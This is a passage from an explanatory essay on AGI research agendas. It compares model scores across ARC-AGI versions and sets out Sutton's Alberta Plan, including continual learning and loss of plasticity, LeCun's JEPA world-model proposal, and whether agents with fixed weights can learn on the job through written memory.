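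The other interpretation is that the test missed what Chollet wanted to measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that his approach may tie AGI so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures only aptitude for those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects to Chollet's definition of intelligence. It accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people mean by the word.

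Models that did well on one version of ARC started near zero on the next. This seems to favour the second interpretation, but the low scores are partly a result of how ARC Prize chooses tasks. It looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so scores at launch would be low even if the earlier progress were entirely real.

Comparing the same model across versions is more informative. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, where the ARC-AGI-3 figures for OpenAI's and Google's newest models match their Provider Adapter scores.

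| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small is almost as good as Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the still puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but much worse at the games of ARC-AGI-3. A model that can work out a rule from examples can't necessarily explore, an ability that ARC-AGI-2 did not test. However, no listed model that scores below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 scores much above 10% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the puzzles, or something that tends to come with it, looks necessary for the games, although strong models may simply be better at everything.

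The benchmark also drew effort that Chollet could not have attracted with a formula nobody can compute. Teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two 2026 contests, and the winners had to publish their methods. But contestants worked on raising their scores on coloured grids, and the parts of the definition about prior training and a wide range of tasks had no effect on the ranking.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will concern the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require genuinely new ideas. These tasks will be harder to score than the grid puzzles and games in the first three versions, whose designers knew the solutions in advance. If the task is to invent something, the designers have no answer to compare with, and they will first have to decide what counts as a new idea.

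## The Alberta Plan and LeCun's proposal, two agendas written after deep learning succeeded

ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. In 2022 two research agendas did something similar for AI as a whole. They identified what deep learning, the most successful approach of the time, still could not do, and tried to explain why. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers and had already produced GPT-3. Both agendas came from leading figures in mainstream AI, unlike most of those from the 2000s. In the Alberta Plan, Rich Sutton and two colleagues blamed the practice of ending a network's learning before anyone uses it, while Yann LeCun mainly blamed what networks learn to predict.

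### An agent with no training phase

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out five to ten years of work on gaps in the understanding of intelligence, not on applications. Sutton called the plan "a direct run at this great prize" (Amii, *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’*, 2022).

The planned agent receives observations and a reward, chooses actions, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. AIXI does the same, but the Alberta agent has limited computing power and lives in a world vastly more complex than itself. It learns from ordinary experience, without prepared training sets or human help. It also has no separate training phase. Its algorithms work the same way at every time step, so if it learns at all, it learns at every step. Sutton and colleagues called this temporal uniformity. Language models differ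 on both points, since their developers prepare the training data and usually stop changing the parameters before release.

The agent has four main parts. The examples imagine a robot that delivers parcels in a hospital.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sums up past experience as a "state" | East corridor, carrying a parcel, battery low |
| Reactive policies | Turn the state into an action immediately | Steer around the trolley |
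| Value functions | Estimate how much reward to expect | A low battery far from the charger is bad |
| Transition model | Predicts the next state and reward | Taking the lift leads to the third floor |

The Alberta Plan's agent runs its perception, policies and value functions at every time step. It plans in the background by imagining actions with its transition model, judging the results with its value functions and adjusting its policies. A good plan may take longer to find than the agent can wait, so the agent can make a safe temporary move first, as a chess player delays a committing move until she is sure of it.

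Sutton and colleagues also said which parts of the agent they did not know how to build. They considered perception the least understood, because nobody knew how an agent should learn to summarize its experience in the way that best serves its other parts.

### Why continual learning comes first

The Alberta Plan addresses the old problem that researchers can't build a complete system without good algorithms for its core abilities, but can't know exactly which abilities it needs until a complete system exists. Sutton and colleagues decided to work on the algorithms and the complete system at the same time and accept some wasted effort. They arranged the work in twelve steps, though they expected researchers to depart from the order.

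| Steps | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Learn continually from examples, first with fixed features and then by finding new ones |
| 3–6 | Predict and act continually in a stream of experience |
| 7–9 | Plan with a learned model, and build a first complete prototype |
| 10–11 | Let the agent set its own subtasks and learn longer courses of action |
| 12 | Use such an agent to amplify the intelligence of a person or another agent |

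The Alberta Plan orders its steps to "front load" the difficulties, so that researchers meet each one in the simplest setting where it occurs. Continual learning (learning throughout use without losing earlier skills) comes first because every other part of the agent depends on it. A policy or a world model that stops learning will go out of date as the world changes.

Step 1 is deliberately simple. A program predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. After each example it corrects its weights:

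new weight = old weight + step size × error × input

Suppose a shop's program predicts sales of 10 boxes of ice cream, and the shop sells 14, so the error is 4. Two of the program's inputs, "hot day" and "Tuesday", are both 1. With a single step size of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.4. But if heat matters and its effect changes during the year, while the day of the week makes no difference, step sizes of 0.5 for heat and 0.01 for Tuesday would be better, raising the weights by 2 and 0.04. Experts usually choose a step size by hand. Sutton and colleagues wanted the program to learn a separate one for every weight.

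Step 2 adds a limit on how many features a system can keep track of, so the system has to decide when to drop one, which one to drop and what to try instead. In step 11, an architecture called Oak applies the same process to everything the agent has learned, including its subtasks and its models of what they lead to. The agent eventually deletes any model that never helps with planning.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

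Neural networks can fail at continual learning in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, they lose old skills as they acquire new ones. In loss of plasticity, they become worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues showed how severe loss of plasticity can be. Their best-known experiment used 700 labelled pictures from each of 1,000 categories in ImageNet.

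1. Take two kinds, such as cats and houses.
2. Train a network to tell them apart, going through 1,200 pictures 250 times.
3. Test it on 200 other pictures of the same two kinds.
4. Take a new pair and carry on training the same network.

There are almost half a million possible pairs, and the tasks do not get harder over time, so falling scores mean the network is getting worse at learning. The networks answered up to 88% correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did only slightly better than a linear network, which only takes a weighted sum of the pixels, and some did worse.

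In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on pictures of five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training it on the old ones. They compared it with a network retrained from scratch each time. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it became a handicap, and at 100 classes the first network's accuracy was 5% lower.

The third experiment used a simulated robot ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed on every attempt. Its surroundings had not changed, but a learning agent's own behaviour changes the data it receives, so the problem it faces can still change.

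Inside the failing networks, many units (the network's artificial neurons) had become inactive or nearly identical to others. Dohare and colleagues therefore modified backpropagation, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights:

1. At each update, give every unit a usefulness score, made up of 99% of its old score and 1% of its present contribution. The contribution is the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
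2. Protect units that are too new to have proved themselves.
3. Occasionally replace the unit with the lowest score. The new unit has random incoming weights, and outgoing weights of zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does.

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. An inactive unit contributes nothing, so its score shrinks by 1% at every update. The replacements are rare, about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units, but they were enough to remove the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment.

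Dohare and colleagues concluded that lasting learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights to reduce errors. Their results only partly support this. L2 regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero without adding randomness, allowed a network to continue improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. But the 100-class network lost plasticity despite having it, and in the ant experiment it kept the weights too small for the robot to keep to a good way of walking.

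The experiments also did not include language models, because a single training run can cost millions of dollars. In a test with scrambled MNIST digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones. The experiments therefore show that networks can lose plasticity, but not how quickly a model with billions of parameters would lose it.

### From the *Nature* paper to Oak Lab

Juliani and Ash (2024) noted in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers outside Alberta had also studied loss of plasticity extensively, in other settings, and had proposed a number of remedies. Prakash, He and colleagues offer a more precise explanation in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Gradient descent trains a network by following the slope of its error surface downward. They found that before a network fails on a new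 task, the surface at its starting point has lost most of its meaningful curvature, which leaves gradient descent little to guide it. If this is the cause, introducing random new units may be only one of several remedies.

DeepMind closed its Alberta office, where Sutton worked, in 2023. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that he intended to set up a non-profit to carry out the Alberta Plan. He then joined the start-up Keen Technologies. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab, named after the architecture in step 11 of the plan.

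Sutton and Javed explained their thinking in Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton said that continual deep learning, which he identified with step 2, was almost the most important step because it "unlocks everything else". He called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them, while randomly generated units would give the network new things to learn with. He hoped to combine these ideas in the next couple of years. Javed added that researchers could not simply apply the method to an existing language model but would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

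Four years into the plan, its second step was therefore still unfinished, though Sutton and colleagues had always said that useful work could begin at any step. Oak Lab's long-term goal, an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, is even further off. Javed said that this was impossible with current technology, since just storing the parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. Sutton replied that computers improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that could do it on 2,000 watts today would be on schedule. His argument assumes that the improvement continues and that the right algorithm exists.

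### LeCun's six modules

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) started from a different failure, that self-driving systems were still less reliable after enormous amounts of training than an adolescent who had learned to drive in about 20 hours. His explanation was that people already have a world model, an internal model of how things behave, so they know without trying it that a car going too fast will skid in a bend. LeCun, then at New York University and Meta, proposed a system of six modules that would learn and use such a model.

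| Module | What it does | Example for a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Attend to the road, not the shop windows |
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world | There is an icy bend ahead |
| World model | Predicts what could happen next | At this speed the car will skid |
| Cost | Rates how bad a state is, now and later | Skidding is very bad |
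| Short-term memory | Keeps track of states and their costs | The last bend was icy too |
| Actor | Proposes actions and looks for the cheapest plan | Brake before the bend |

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts their results, and the cost module scores them. The actor then improves its proposal. LeCun wanted every module to be differentiable, so the system can calculate how a slight change in an action would change the final cost. Once the system has a good plan, it carries out the first action or the first few.

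LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal because it has to break a complex task into subgoals, and he did not specify how. He also warned that the search for good actions might be very difficult in practice.

### Why not predict words or pixels?

LeCun thought that predicting words works well for text because a model can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary. Video has no comparable list of possible frames, since even a 10-by-10 grid of black and white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

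One of LeCun's examples is a car approaching a fork in the road. Suppose the car is equally likely to go left or right, and a program has to predict a single picture of what happens next. A pixel on the left road will be 1 if the car is there and 0 if it isn't. Guessing 0 or 1 for that pixel gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 gives 0.25. The prediction with the lowest average error is therefore a faint car on both roads, which never happens. Early programs that predicted video did produce blurry pictures.

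A program can avoid the blur by choosing one possible future, and later video models did so. But it still has to produce every pixel, including ones that don't matter to a driver, such as the leaves at the roadside. LeCun therefore proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a description of the future instead of the future itself:

1. An encoder turns the present scene into a representation, a list of numbers.
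2. Another encoder does the same for what happens next.
3. A predictor tries to work out the later representation from the earlier one. An extra variable can stand for what nobody can know in advance, such as which way the car will turn.
4. Training reduces the error of this prediction.

This creates a new problem, called collapse. If the encoders turn every scene into the same list of numbers, the prediction is always perfect but the system has learned nothing. Training therefore also has to push the representations to contain as much information about the scenes as possible.

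A JEPA's task is less well-posed than next-word prediction because each JEPA helps define its own target, so a lower error doesn't show that it has learned more. Researchers have to judge it by its performance on another task, such as controlling a robot.

LeCun objected to learning from words alone for a different reason. He argued in 2022 that much of common sense does not appear in any text, and that language models' common sense was therefore very shallow. The judgement that it is very shallow is harder to defend as stated now that models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Physical skills are a fairer test, because he thought text left them out.

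### JEPA models and robot arms

The largest test so far is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 and trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Meta's researchers then used only about 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that also takes actions into account, V-JEPA 2-AC. Given a picture of the goal, it searches for actions whose predicted result has a representation close to the picture's. Without further training, it controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. The researchers reported that it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else.

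*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, gives the planning time as about 16 seconds per action, against about 4 minutes for a comparable system that generates pixels. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim about efficiency. Sixteen seconds is still too slow to catch a falling cup, and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) attributes the delay to the repeated search over sequences of actions.

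The evidence that generating pixels is the wrong objective is weaker. Dreamer, the program that learned more than 150 tasks, also plans with compact representations, but it learns them partly by reconstructing images. Its success suggests that a program can learn by reconstructing pixels and still plan without generating them.

Later work has exposed other limits. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the planning results of earlier JEPA models "promising yet still limited". LeCun considered it essential for a world model to represent several possible futures, but many JEPA models predict only one. *VJEPA* (2026) presents a version that predicts a range of futures, but according to *From Generation to Simulation*, researchers have studied this idea only in theory and in toy experiments.

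*RoboJEPA* (2026) takes the more familiar route of scaling up. It keeps V-JEPA's encoder and trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of recordings from different robots, to find out how performance grows with more data and parameters. LeCun argued that scaling up existing models was not enough. He could be right that a different architecture is needed and still have to scale that architecture up.

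### What each side would accept as an answer

| | Alberta Plan | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Learning that never stops | A world model learned mostly by watching |
| Main source of knowledge | The agent's own actions and rewards | Observation, since real mistakes are costly |
| What the agent wants | As much reward as possible | As little built-in "discomfort" as possible |
| A convincing result | An agent that learns well indefinitely in a changing world, without expert tuning | A system that learns a hierarchy of concepts from video and plans with it |

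The two standards can conflict. V-JEPA 2 would not satisfy Sutton because it learned in separate phases, and its encoder stopped changing before it ever controlled a robot. LeCun's standard would rule out an agent that kept learning forever but had to crash a thousand cars before it could drive. Sutton's standard is easier to check. Dohare and colleagues could show loss of plasticity with a falling performance curve, but LeCun doesn't specify a test for whether common sense emerges from a good world model, as he hopes it may.

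The two agendas agree on more than the table suggests. Both call for agents that plan with a learned model that doesn't predict raw observations. The Alberta agent's transition model predicts states rather than camera images. In the interview, Sutton claimed that the field had no examples of a system learning a model and then planning with it. Dreamer and V-JEPA 2-AC look like counterexamples. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, which is more plausible. V-JEPA 2-AC can move a cup to match a picture of the goal, but it can't work out that making breakfast requires finding the cups first. LeCun also called planning at several levels "largely unsolved", so the two agendas identify the same gap despite starting from different failures.

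### Old questions in new agendas

Several of these questions were already on the lists from the 2000s. Goertzel's question about which parameters should keep changing during use underlies the first steps of the Alberta Plan. Voss wanted a system that learned while it ran, from its own exploration and its trainers. Wang's question of what a system with limited resources should forget reappears in step 2 of the plan as the choice of which feature to drop.

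Researchers can now use measurements to study some of these questions. Goertzel could ask about changing parameters, but he had no data showing that a standard network gets worse as it continues to learn. Deep learning made the question precise by providing a working system that failed in a particular way.

LeCun's proposal also partly answers the Singularity Institute's question about goals. One part of his cost module, the intrinsic cost, is fixed, so the agent's basic drives should stay the same however much the rest of it learns. But the intrinsic cost is computed from the output of the perception module, which does learn. If that module came to represent a dangerous state as a safe one, the intrinsic cost would score it as safe.

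### Can a model with fixed weights learn on the job?

Many developers expect present methods to supply these missing abilities. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* places Sutton and LeCun among researchers who think language models are a dead end. Sutton was more generous in the interview, calling them an "amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He complained that they do not learn while people use them, because their weights never change.

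His interviewers replied that language models remember facts about their users and learn within a conversation. They also mentioned the programming company Cursor, which does update its models' weights based on use. Javed accepted Cursor as a real case of continual learning. But Cursor combines data from many users into one large update, so a person can't teach their own copy something specific. A naive update from a single example would damage what the model already knew.

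The best evidence for the developers comes from systems that learn without changing their weights at all. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 by keeping track of what it had discovered over hundreds of moves. Other agents learn from one task to the next. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a programming agent can do this:

1. It repairs a program and receives feedback.
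2. It writes or revises a skill in ordinary language, such as a rule for checking the first and last items of a list.
3. It stores the skill, and reads it again when a similar problem comes up.

Written memory has an advantage over weights because people can move it from one model to another. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that its agents' stored experience remained valuable when transferred between models in either direction. An organisation could therefore share one agent's experience with all the others, or keep that experience when it replaces the model.

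But the old problems can return when an agent learns through notes. In the programming example, a rule learned from one kind of bug can enter the instructions for another kind through shared memory, so the agent has to decide where each rule applies. This resembles catastrophic forgetting because new learning interferes with other work, although the model's weights have not changed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that memory is the route to continual learning but concedes that current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". It adds that many benchmarks test whether an agent can recall its past but not whether this improves its actions.

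Some skills may also be hard to write down. Javed gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. A robot could store the advice "watch your feet" in its notes, but it would still need to produce hundreds of precisely timed movements, which it might not be able to do with fixed weights.

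Developers could instead train models in simulations of everything the models are likely to encounter. The interviewers pointed out that some self-driving companies had done this successfully. Sutton and Javed replied with what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so there will always be something left to learn. Javed added that engineers have to notice when a simulation is wrong and fix it. This point gets weaker as AI agents do more of the engineering.

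An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could have one agent work at a job for six months with fixed weights, keeping notes, while another did the same work with weights that kept changing. They could then give both agents new tasks from that job, along with a copy of the first agent that had no notes. If the agent with notes did better than the copy without them and as well as the agent whose weights had changed, Sutton would be right that agents need to keep learning but wrong that their weights have to change.
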